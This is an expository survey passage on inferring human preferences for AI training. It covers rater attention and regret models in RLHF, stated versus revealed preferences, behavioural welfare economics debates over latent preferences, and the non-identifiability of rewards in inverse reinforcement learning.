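Here Δ is the difference in value the rater would see if she took everything relevant into account, β is how much attention she gives this pair, and η is the influence of things unrelated to value, such as the order or layout of the answers. A near-even split can mean that the answers are about equally good (Δ is small) or that the difference is large but hard to spot (β is small). Under the standard formula, a near-even split always implies that the answers are about equally good. The second case is more dangerous because it includes fluent answers with serious hidden errors.

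Uneven attention can produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, worth 2, 1 and 0. To illustrate it with an invented story, suppose C contains a factual error. B states the correct fact plainly, so raters who see B next to C notice the error, and 88% choose B. A is the best and fullest answer but mentions the fact only in passing, so only 60% prefer it to C. The share who prefer A to B is also 60%.

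In log-odds, A beats B by 0.4, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 0.4. If each answer had a single score, the first two numbers would add up to the third, and they don't. The standard method finds the scores that fit best overall. If the three pairs come up equally often, it gives A a score of about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C zero. B gets the highest score because it beat C by so much, and more labels would not change this.

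Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose the true difference between two answers is 1, and we want to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound on the number of labels needed is 4 when β is 1 and 325 when β is 0.1. The bound grows with the square of the drop in attention.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, he had 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds broke the adding-up rule, compared with 2.5% expected from chance, and fewer than 1% of simulations produced a result that large. A single score per model therefore can't fully explain the votes, though it comes very close. Limited attention is one possible reason, but the votes also pool many people and topics, and a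 group can have circular majorities even if every member is consistent. The result also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side.

His second dataset comes from a test of perception, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference was known. The effect of a given difference on choice was six times as strong for the most sensitive person as for the least sensitive. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds at the largest difference. A single choice gives almost no information about the size of the difference, so response times add information that the choices lack. It is not yet known whether response times would help with chatbot answers, where a slow response might only mean that the text was long.

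Xing argues that developers should collect better measurements, starting with response times, but he doesn't offer a procedure for correcting the labels. His standard is the judgement a rater would reach after considering everything relevant, under the criterion the developer intends. That is a reasonable target for checking facts or safety, but a rater who thought for longer might reject the developer's criterion.

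### What raters expect the system to do next

Developers also use human comparisons to train robots and simulated cars, where each option is a short clip of behaviour. They usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and prefer the higher total. In 2022, Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed instead that people judge how far each action falls short of the best one available, a shortfall they called regret.

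Suppose a driver loses 1 point for every step until she arrives, with no discounting. In one clip the car takes two steps towards its destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. Under the regret model, a step in the right direction scores 0 and a step in the wrong direction scores −2, one point for the step and one for the extra distance still to cover. The totals are then 0 and −4, and with β = 1 the formula predicts that about 98% of people prefer the first clip.

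Several later papers build on this idea. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to get raters to follow the model that the developer assumes, for instance by training them. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to chatbots, on the view that raters compare an answer with better ones they can imagine. In *SP3O* (2026), raters need to understand only what the present system would go on to do, not what a perfect one would do.

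The regret model assumes that raters picture flawless behaviour after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this with whatever the rater believes the system will do. Suppose a safe road is worth 0 to a car, and a cliff road is worth 1 if the car handles it well and −1 if it doesn't. A rater who expects perfect driving prefers the cliff road. But if the trained car will mishandle it 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2 on average, and her preference teaches the car to choose the worse road.

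They define the ideal belief as the one that produces the best-performing system after training. In a simplified setting with noiseless preferences, they prove that a wrong belief about one action lowers the system's expected return by at most the size of the error divided by 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. With δ = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the error.

They also simulated raters and a system that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The system took random steps at a fixed rate, but the rate the raters assumed could be wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

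| Rate the rater assumes | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. At a true rate of 0.1, raters who expected no mistakes did better than raters who expected the true rate, so the results depend on more than how well belief matches ability.

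Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their judgements. They showed one group a video of a simulated car driving well and another a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, while a third group saw neither. Everyone then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Among the 138 people in the final analysis, those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the third, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. The crash may also have affected people's choices by making them think about danger in general. People who saw it wrote more negatively about the car's skills, which supports the explanation that their beliefs about the car affected their choices but doesn't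 rule out the other.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend correcting the rater rather than the data, by showing raters typical examples of the system's current behaviour before they judge. They warn that a misleading selection would manipulate the raters. Answers are judged by how well the system performs once trained, so a rater who knows exactly what she wants can still give the wrong answer because she overestimates the system. The experiments involved cars and grids. For language models, the idea probably matters more in long tasks than in a chatbot's single reply, which has no later steps to go wrong.

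### Stating preferences or showing them

An AI agent acting for someone can learn what she wants from her instructions or infer it from her past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods with 267 adults in the United States. Each person chose between two gambles 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on her behalf. Later she made 13 similar choices. The researchers gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 her first 13 choices and another her instructions, and asked each to predict her later choices.

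The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given the instructions 71%. With no information about the person, the model was right 65% of the time. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. The instructions seem to have done worse mainly because people wrote them badly, since accuracy rose to 73% when Claude wrote instructions based on the 13 choices. An ordinary expected-utility model with random error, fitted to each person's choices, was right 75% of the time.

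Ellis and Huang also counted how many times, from zero to four, each person broke expected utility in the first set of gambles with a reversal like the one between the $3,000 and $4,000 prizes, in either direction. For people with no reversals, choices and instructions worked about equally well. Each further reversal went with a drop of 4.1 percentage points for instructions but only 2.6 for choices, so choices had the largest advantage for the people with the most reversals. Ellis and Huang suggest that these people have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words. Carelessness could also explain part of the pattern, since someone who picked at random would show two of the four reversals on average and would be hard to predict.

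People were poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one copy did better, 56% chose that copy to make their decisions, which is not significantly different from guessing.

The match rate measures how well an agent predicts a person's choices, not whether those choices are good for her. An agent that copied every reversal would score 100%, while one that corrected the reversals to fit expected utility would lose a point each time the person repeated one, even if she would have welcomed the correction. The experiment therefore shows that people's choices predict their future choices better than their own descriptions do, but it does not settle whether an agent should repeat someone's biases.

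RLHF may make language models worse at copying people in some settings. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 models before and after training to match human preferences, using more than 10,000 real decisions. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the versions from before this training predicted people better by nearly 10 to 1. The versions from after it did better on simple one-round games and on choices between gambles, where people stay closer to what theory recommends. Ellis and Huang used gambles, a setting that favours models trained this way.

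## The view that inconsistent choices hide no single ranking

Correction and inverse reinforcement learning both assume that a single ranking lies behind a person's inconsistent choices. Some economists and philosophers doubt this. If they are right, a woman who orders an apple for next week and then takes chocolate on the day may have no true favourite for a better choice model to find. She would have made two judgements under different conditions without settling the conflict between them.

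Economists have responded to this doubt in two main ways. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel still want to judge what is better for a person, but only from her choices, and they accept that some options will stay unranked. Robert Sugden and his co-authors argue that the search for a hidden ranking rests on a mistaken picture of the mind, and Sugden would rather value people's opportunities to choose.

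### Ranking only what the choices agree on

Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2008) sets out the framework he developed with Rangel. An analyst describes each decision as a choice situation (X, d), where X is the set of options and d is the ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a feature of the setting that may affect the choice but that the analyst doesn't count as part of what the person gets. Examples of ancillary conditions are the time of the choice, the way a shop presents the goods, and which option is the default.

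The analyst has to decide which features belong to the options and which belong to the setting, where they count as ancillary conditions. Bernheim suggests asking whether a feature would change if someone else chose for the person. Her hunger when she eats the snack would be the same whoever ordered it, so it belongs to the option. Her hunger when she orders is a fact about the person ordering, so it is an ancillary condition. By the same test, the time of ordering is an ancillary condition, so the analyst can't explain away the snack reversal by treating an apple ordered early as a different good from one ordered late.

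Let C(X, d) be whatever she would choose from X under condition d. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over option y, written x P* y, when

y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) that offers both x and y.

In words, she never chooses y when she could have x. The woman with the two snacks chooses the apple in one situation and the chocolate in another, though both are available each time. Neither is unambiguously chosen over the other, so the analyst leaves them unranked. Between 18% and 38% of the Amsterdam workers who asked for fruit in advance also took it on the day. If they chose fruit under every other condition too, the analyst could rank it higher for them.

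Many economists would discard the choice made on the day, because temptation may have distorted it. Bernheim replies that someone could equally discard the choice made in advance, arguing that people appreciate a pleasure properly only when it is in front of them and overthink it from a distance. He finds neither position clearly better, so he keeps both choices.

He also doubts that the person can settle the matter by choosing between her own choices. Ferreira would ask Norah which of her two choices she would want herself to repeat. But Norah would have to answer at a distance, before the next snack arrives, and the dispute is about whether to trust choices made at a distance. A further choice about whether to trust that answer would raise the same problem.

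The relation P* can leave some pairs of options unranked even when the setting never changes. Suppose someone picks an apple over crisps, crisps over nuts, and nuts over an apple, but picks the apple when all three are on offer. The apple is unambiguously chosen over crisps, and crisps over nuts. The apple and the nuts stay unranked, because she has chosen each when the other was available. Bernheim and Rangel proved that P* never forms a cycle, provided the analyst knows what she would choose from every finite set of options. They also proved that P* ranks every pair that can be ranked without placing another available option above one she chose.

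### How much stays unranked

Because P* is this cautious, it can leave much unranked. In the earlier snack example, the apple is worth 25 when it arrives and 200 in the next period, the chocolate is worth 100 in each, and the person multiplies everything that isn't immediate by b = 0.5. Bernheim and Rangel showed that, for someone who discounts this way, the apple must pass a demanding test to be unambiguously chosen. Its value with b applied again for every period of delay must exceed the chocolate's value as she sees it at the start.

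One period before the snack arrives, the two sides of the test are

apple: 0.5 × 25 + 0.25 × 200 = 62.5,

chocolate: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100.

The apple fails the test, and the chocolate fails the reverse test by 75 to 112.5, so the snacks stay unranked, as expected. But the apple would pass only if its later benefit rose from 200 to more than 350, even though she would pick it both in advance and on the day if that benefit were anything above 250.

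The gap arises because Bernheim and Rangel's result covers every possible way of staging the decision. Suppose the apple's later benefit is 300, and someone offers her the apple or the chocolate one period early. If she takes the apple, she can swap it on the day for a treat worth 190 at once and nothing afterwards. On the day, the apple would be worth 25 + 0.5 × 300 = 175, so she would swap. Seen from the start, the treat is worth only 95 and the chocolate 100. She foresees the swap and takes the chocolate, even though she prefers the apple to the chocolate at both dates. Bernheim accepts that an analyst might reasonably leave out such staged decisions and count only those settled at a single moment. The apple would then need a later benefit of just over 250 to rank above the chocolate.

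Random error causes a more basic difficulty. A Boltzmann-rational person has some chance of choosing every option, so if every slip counted, P* would rank nothing. An analyst therefore has to decide which choices were slips before applying the relation. Bernheim sees two problems with going by what the person chooses most often. There are many ways to count situations, and they can give different majorities. The person may also decide best in a rare situation, for instance because it is the only one that presents the facts clearly.

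### Setting aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding

An analyst can shorten the list of unranked options by removing some choices from the evidence. In a later paper, Bernheim points out that economists often use circular reasoning to decide which choices to remove: they identify mistakes as choices that conflict with true preferences, and identify true preferences from choices that aren't mistakes. To avoid this, he defines a mistake without mentioning preferences, as a choice in which the person misunderstood her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and would have chosen another available option without the misunderstanding.

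His example is an American in London who looks left and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. An observer can discount this choice without a theory of the man's values, because he believed the road was clear, and he looks both ways and waits when he remembers where the traffic comes from.

Bernheim applies the definition to an experiment on investments that he ran with Ambuehl and Lusardi. One asset is a $10 investment that grows by 6% a day for 15 days, and another pays $24 after 15 days, which is the same amount apart from rounding. Suppose a man would pay up to $14 for the first and $20 for the second. The difference alone does not show an error, since the two descriptions might draw his attention to different things he cares about. But if he also fails a test on compound interest, the analyst can set aside his answer about the first asset and value both at $20. If he passes,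 the analyst must keep both answers and can say only that the payment is worth between $14 and $20 to him.

The researchers used this method to evaluate a course on compound interest. People who took it knew more afterwards, and their valuations of the complicated assets moved in the right direction on average. But they were responding to the course's motivational rhetoric rather than its substance, so their valuations changed indiscriminately and their decisions did not improve overall. The course would have looked like a success if the researchers had measured only knowledge or the average change.

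Bernheim requires strong evidence before a choice is called a mistake. Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax, and treated purchases under the ordinary labels as mistakes. Bernheim objects that their own survey showed that shoppers knew about the tax. The new labels might have corrected an oversight at the shelf, but they might also have changed how shoppers felt about paying.

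By this standard, both snack choices count, because the Amsterdam workers knew what apples and chocolate bars were. So does the back-pain patient's decision to refuse an operation with a 25% risk of death, even though an analyst who corrected her choices with prospect theory would advise her to have it. An analyst who follows Bernheim could overrule her only with evidence that she misunderstood the risk or the outcomes, and a weighting formula fitted to other people's choices doesn't show that she did.

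### The rational agent inside the shell

Sugden and his co-authors make a more general case against latent preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, examine the idea that analysts can recover what a person really prefers by removing the effects of her errors. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Purifiers count a choice as a mistake when it differs from what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

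2. Those hypothetical choices can serve as a standard only if they don't depend on context themselves. Otherwise the purifier faces the original conflict again.

3. Purifiers say that they respect the person's own judgement of what is good for her. They therefore can't explain the consistency of her latent preferences by an outside measure, such as her health. It has to come from her own reasoning.

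4. So they must assume that she has some way of reasoning that would produce a consistent ranking if nothing interfered with it.

5. Neither psychology nor the theory of rational choice describes such a way of reasoning. The theory of rational choice lists conditions that consistent preferences meet, but doesn't explain how anyone comes to have preferences that meet them.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purifiers picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which gives the agent poor information and carries out its decisions badly. Psychologists study the shell, but nobody has explained how the inner agent thinks.

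Most of the dispute is about the fourth step, because a purifier might say that consistency is what remains when the errors are gone. Infante and colleagues answer with a thought experiment. Joe chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing everything ever published. He knows what each food would do for his health and how much he would enjoy it. But he may find that no fact or rule of logic determines how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. He still feels drawn to the food at the front of the counter, and he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by taking it. If so, Joe's choices could depend on the display even with perfect reasoning.

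A critic could insist that a fully rational person must have a complete ranking. SuperReasoner could then invent one, arbitrarily if necessary, but we would learn nothing from it about what Joe wants. I find this the most persuasive part of the argument. It shows that removing errors won't necessarily uncover latent preferences, though people may sometimes have them.

We have no reason to expect system 2, the deliberate system, to hold a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own. Infante and colleagues argue that it evolved later than the automatic system 1 and may mainly help system 1 with hard problems. This is their reply to a purifier who looks for the inner agent in system 2, on which Peysakhovich's welfare ranking for the dieter relies.

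They also criticise Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker's method of correcting utilities with prospect theory. The method treats probability weighting as an error, but someone who has been told that an outcome has a 1% chance will presumably say 1% when asked. She chooses *as if* she held a false belief about the probability, which is different from holding one.

Infante and colleagues would accept the same calculation if an adviser claimed only to be adjusting a patient's answers to fit expected utility, and not to have found preferences that the patient already had. Economists often have to tidy data to fit a model. If a model of unemployment gives every worker one home, for example, they have to assign a single address to people who have two or none. Whoever must decide on the woman's behalf could then use her corrected utility of 0.57 for life with back pain as a working figure, but it would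 not be a reason to tell her that her own answer was wrong. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker partly anticipate this view by acknowledging that the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial.

Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's framework as similar to purification, because it also removes choices that a person made with impaired reasoning. The similarity is limited because Bernheim doesn't expect the remaining choices to agree with each other, and in his later paper he explicitly rejects the idea of true preferences. He thinks that people combine the many sides of their experience into an overall judgement only when they have to choose or answer a question, and that the weight they give each side may depend on the setting.

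### Can purification do without an inner agent?

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues criticise, agrees with them that there is no inner rational agent but denies that purification needs one. He argues that a statement about what someone would prefer if she were rational can be true whatever process produced her attitudes.

His second answer concerns evidence. Beck (2022), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, reports his example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets each binge straight afterwards. Hausman thinks we can tell from these facts that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. He also considers reversals between gambles a misleading test of purification, since some theories of rational choice allow them. Infante and colleagues replied that the sugar example makes sense only if we assume an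 inner agent after all. (Hausman's third answer concerns opportunity and comes up below.)

Beck tries to break this deadlock by separating two ideas of rationality. On the procedural idea, a preference is rational if the person reached it by reasoning correctly, which does seem to require something like an inner agent. On the structural idea, her attitudes only need to fit together, so her purified preferences are those of an imaginary version of her whose attitudes fit together and are otherwise as close as possible to her actual ones.

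In the sugar example, the woman intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes that the choice is up to her. Structural rationality requires anyone with those three attitudes to intend to choose fruit. She intends to choose cake, so her attitudes clash, and changing that intention would remove the clash. This doesn't require that part of her mind had already worked it out, since a friend could have pointed it out to her.

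But she could also remove the clash by giving up her intention to stay healthy. That too is a single change, and it makes cake the purified preference. Beck accepts that several coherent versions of a person may be equally close to the actual person, and he breaks the tie with outside evidence, such as the common belief that health is usually good for people. This is sensible as advice, but the purified ranking then no longer comes only from the woman's own attitudes. Beck grants that defenders of purification may have to accept some assumptions about welfare they had hoped to avoid.

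The snack reversal is harder for Beck's account than the sugar binge. The woman wants an apple on one Monday and chocolate on the next, and she may never hold two clashing attitudes at the same time. Beck notes that philosophers have mostly worked out what rationality requires of attitudes held at one moment, and that interesting cases of purification will also need requirements that apply over time. Until someone supplies them, his account gives no basis for saying that she has made an error.

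Johanna Thoma, another philosopher, has argued that inconsistent choices may reflect permissible trade-offs rather than error. A person may have good reason to care about both her health and the pleasure of chocolate, and no duty to weigh them the same way every time. If so, she can eat the chocolate one day and refuse it the next, and both choices are acceptable.

Beck also discusses a worry, which he traces to Thoma, that satisfying purified preferences needn't make a person better off if she doesn't have those preferences. He replies that purified preferences are only *evidence* of what is good for her. He relies on Hausman and Michael McPherson's account, in which preferences are a good but fallible guide to welfare if they concern the person's own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and contain no rational flaws. Roberto Fumagalli objected in 2021 that few preferences meet these conditions,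 and that we need a theory of welfare to tell when a preference concerns welfare.

Fumagalli went on to defend informed preferences in 2025. An informed-preference standard can be less ambitious than full purification. An adviser who asks only what a person would choose if she knew the relevant facts can correct her false belief about the sugar in a snack without assuming that better information would give her a complete ranking.

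### Valuing opportunity

In 2004 Sugden proposed an alternative, an opportunity criterion, that does not depend on people's preferences being consistent. It values people's freedom to get what they choose, whatever their reasons. A canteen that offers both apples and chocolate gives the woman more opportunity than one that offers either alone. Someone using this criterion does not have to decide which snack is better for her.

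The criterion suits the view that economists advise citizens rather than a planner. Infante and colleagues observe that welfare economists usually address an imaginary planner who wants to do people good and so needs to know what is good for them. If economists instead treat citizens as in charge and officials as their agents, they need to ask what citizens would want from those agents. People who know that their choices depend on context might still want officials to respect those choices.

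Hausman's third answer to the critique is that opportunity is not all that matters. People sometimes choose badly, and someone who cares about them will care about the results as well as their freedom to choose. The two concerns can conflict, as they do for the walker who takes a longer route to avoid a doughnut shop. The longer route is an extra option, so the opportunity criterion counts it in her favour. But closing the shop during her diet would reduce her opportunities, even if she had asked for it.

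Some of this disagreement is about values, and more data on choices won't resolve it. A 2026 paper by Guilhem Lecouteux and Mitrouchev discusses the values that each method presupposes, including consumer autonomy. Bernheim gives two kinds of reason for respecting people's choices: doing so may tend to make them better off, or self-determination may matter in itself. Someone who accepts only the first reason should be willing to overrule a choice when there is good evidence that it does harm, but someone who accepts the second may still refuse.

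Appeals to autonomy can also support different conclusions. Hausman and Welch define autonomy as a person's control over her own evaluations and choices, and object to nudges that exploit flaws in her thinking without persuading her. Infante and colleagues respond that real people always choose through ordinary psychological processes, so only the inner rational agent could make choices that psychology never sways. For them, respecting the woman means respecting the choices she makes, including those that depend on where the canteen puts the cake.

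### What an assistant would do with a partial ranking

The shopping assistant that orders the woman's snacks could follow Bernheim and Rangel by storing a partial ranking instead of a score for every snack. If she never takes crisps when an apple or chocolate is available, it can stop ordering crisps. It would record the apple and the chocolate as unranked rather than as equally good. The difference is that a small discount on either snack would be enough to decide between them if they were equally good, but usually isn't enough when they are unranked.

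When a good has a price, a partial ranking gives a range of values for it. Bernheim gives the example of someone whose lowest acceptable price for an object varies between $3 and $5 depending on how the question is put, with no sign that she misunderstood it. An assistant selling the object for her could accept an offer of $6 and refuse one of $2 without asking, but it should ask her about an offer of $4.

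The obvious way to deal with unranked options is to let the person choose, which also fits Sugden's view, but the assistant must still decide when to ask. She will probably choose the apple if it asks a week ahead and the chocolate if it asks at snack time. An assistant that always asked in advance would favour one side of the conflict while appearing neutral. It could let her decide when to be asked, but she would be making that choice in advance too. Keeping both snacks in stock would preserve her opportunity to choose but would not help her resist the chocolate.

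The assistant can't always ask the person. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker designed their correction partly for such cases, as when a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. A partial ranking might rule out some treatments but leave two. The doctor then needs another rule to choose between them, such as expected utility with corrected values or a general presumption in favour of survival. Under Infante and colleagues' argument, she may use such a rule but should defend it as her own, not as the patient's hidden preference.

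## Whether choices can separate preference from bias

Defenders of correction and of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first disagree with those who doubt that latent preferences exist about whether choices can show what a person wants separately from how she errs. Even if she has one consistent ranking, and an observer can predict everything she will ever do, her behaviour alone does not determine that ranking.

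### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person's behaviour as the product of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is a choice model in the widest sense, one that turns any reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and confusion. If π is the person's policy, every pair (p, R) with p(R) = π explains their behaviour perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows π exactly, so watching the person for longer can't help.

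Take a man who always picks tea when someone offers him tea or coffee. At least three pairs explain him:

1. He is rational, and his reward is 1 for tea and 0 for coffee.

2. He is anti-rational, meaning that he always takes the option he values least, and his reward is −1 for tea and 0 for coffee.

3. He is indifferent. His reward is 0 for both drinks, and his planner puts out "tea" whatever reward function it receives.

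All three predict tea every time, but an assistant would bring him tea if it believed the first, would bring coffee if it believed the second, and could bring either if it believed the third.

The third planner also gives a proof of the general theorem. It outputs "tea" for every reward function, so it is compatible with all of them, including one on which he strongly prefers coffee. A planner like this can be built for any policy, so no behaviour rules out any reward function.

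Armstrong and Mindermann then ask whether the assistant could at least limit its worst-case loss. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1. If the assistant serves tea and the man values coffee at 1 and tea at −1, he loses 2, the largest loss possible. Choosing the drink by coin toss cuts the worst expected loss to 1. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues implies that no strategy can guarantee a better result in general, because whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible.

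### Why simplicity doesn't help

The obvious reply is that nobody would believe in a man who hates tea and always drinks it. Many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually get by with a preference for simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing, and their argument has four steps:

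1. A program that describes a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the behaviour. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.

2. A short program can turn the behaviour into any of the three explanations above. For the rational one, it gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, and adds a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

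3. The three explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

4. An explanation that a sensible judge would accept is probably longer, because it has to say how large each bias is and when it operates.

The fourth step is easiest to see with anchoring. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. As well as including anchoring, the planner has to specify how strong the effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people it affects most.

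A separate argument shows that preferring simpler explanations can't even establish whether a person wants the things she pursues or dreads them. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p with −R produces exactly the same behaviour as p with R, and its description is longer by only two minus signs.

The claims about the three simple pairs and the reversed sign are proven, but only for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. The restriction is needed because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. The fourth step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people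 about gambles in which common choices violate expected utility theory. Participants disagreed over which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

Two explanations that are "about as simple" can still get very different probabilities. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program, so a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. In a language where the two minus signs add ten bits, the prior would strongly favour the explanation that the man likes tea. That result would come from the choice of language, not from the man's behaviour.

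Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add a *normative assumption*, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation can't supply this assumption. They note that people judge one another's irrationality all the time and often agree, so people must already share some such assumptions. Asking the person what she wants still requires one, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret, and even the order of the questions can change what people report about their values.

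A modest assumption, that people pursue what they value more often than they avoid it, is enough to rule out the tea-hater. It doesn't help with the woman in the doughnut shop, because liking doughnuts and giving in to temptation are both recognisably human, so the choice of assumption matters in cases like hers.

### The ambiguity that remains when the choice model is known

A milder problem remains even if the observer knows exactly how a person turns rewards into actions, because several reward functions can produce the same policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this partial identifiability and work out its extent for the usual choice models in IRL, including perfectly optimal and Boltzmann-rational choice. They don't expect the ambiguity to go away, because a person can have different reasons for doing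 the same thing.

Suppose an observer knows that a woman plans rationally with a discount factor of 0.9 between evening and lunchtime, and sees her pack a lunch every evening. Perhaps packing is a chore that costs her 2, the packed lunch is worth 10 the next day, and a bought lunch would be worth 5. Packing is then worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7 in the evening, and not packing is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Or perhaps she enjoys packing, which gives her 7, and gets 0 from eating the result. Packing is again worth 7 in total. (On days when she has a packed lunch, the second reward function also takes 10 off every other lunchtime option, so she still eats what she packed.)

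These two reward functions belong to a family that Rawat and Rust describe. Take any function h that gives a number to each state. Then

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + δ × (the average of h over the next state) − h(s)

produces the same behaviour as r. In the example, h is 10 when she has a packed lunch and 0 otherwise. The formula moves value from one moment to another without changing which plan is best.

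The difference affects what she does when circumstances change, such as when the office fridge breaks, so that every packed lunch spoils and she has to buy one. If packing is a chore, it is now worth −2 + 4.5 = 2.5, less than the 4.5 she gets without packing, so she stops. If she enjoys it, packing is worth 7 + 4.5 = 11.5, and she keeps packing lunches that she will throw away. An assistant that packed for her would help if she finds packing a chore, but would deprive her of something she likes if she enjoys it.

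Some extra facts would remove this ambiguity. With 10 states and 3 actions in each, there are 30 rewards to find but only 20 independent choice probabilities, so the observer is one number short in each state. Economists often fill the gap by assuming they know the reward for one action in every state. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee and colleagues set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. If such an assumption is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly but gives the wrong rewards.

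Observing choices in a second environment can also reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two environments determine the rewards up to a constant, provided they differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. The broken fridge is an example of such a difference. Some predictions are the same for every reward function in the set, so an observer who wants only those predictions doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity.

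Observing a person in more environments never removes the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A rational woman and an anti-rational woman with the opposite rewards would both pack lunches while the fridge worked and stop when it broke.

### Known goals and near-optimal behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data with as few added assumptions as possible. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough to distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser, so they also tried assuming either that the observer knows the rewards in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

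The simulated people moved around small grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically (naively or with foresight of their own lapses), looked only a few steps ahead, or overestimated or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. Each of these six types also had a noisy version, for twelve in total. A neural network served as the planner, taking a map and a reward function as input and producing a policy.

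When the observer knew the rewards for 7,000 tasks, the researchers trained this network on those tasks, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained behaviour in another 1,000. When the observer knew no rewards, they first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks. For comparison, they also trained the network to copy an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner without adjusting it further.

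The table gives the share of the maximum true reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred rewards, averaged over the twelve types. The last column shows how often each method predicted the noise-free optimal walker's actions after the walls moved.

| Method | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume an optimal planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
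| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn planner and rewards together | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together with no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating the theorem. Without a normative assumption, the method predicted actions best but learned almost nothing about what the walkers wanted. Its score was 2.6% for all twelve types, which suggests that the inferred rewards hardly depended on the behaviour and that the planner alone accounted for the actions, much like the man whose planner always outputs "tea".

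Both assumptions made the inference work, but the success was limited because planning with a neural network lost reward. For the noise-free optimal walker, an exact planner earned 98.1%, against 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this conclusion for the six noise-free types, where an exact planner that wrongly assumed optimality beat both learning methods each time. Over all twelve types, though, that planner averaged only 71.9%, because it failed badly on several of the noisy ones.

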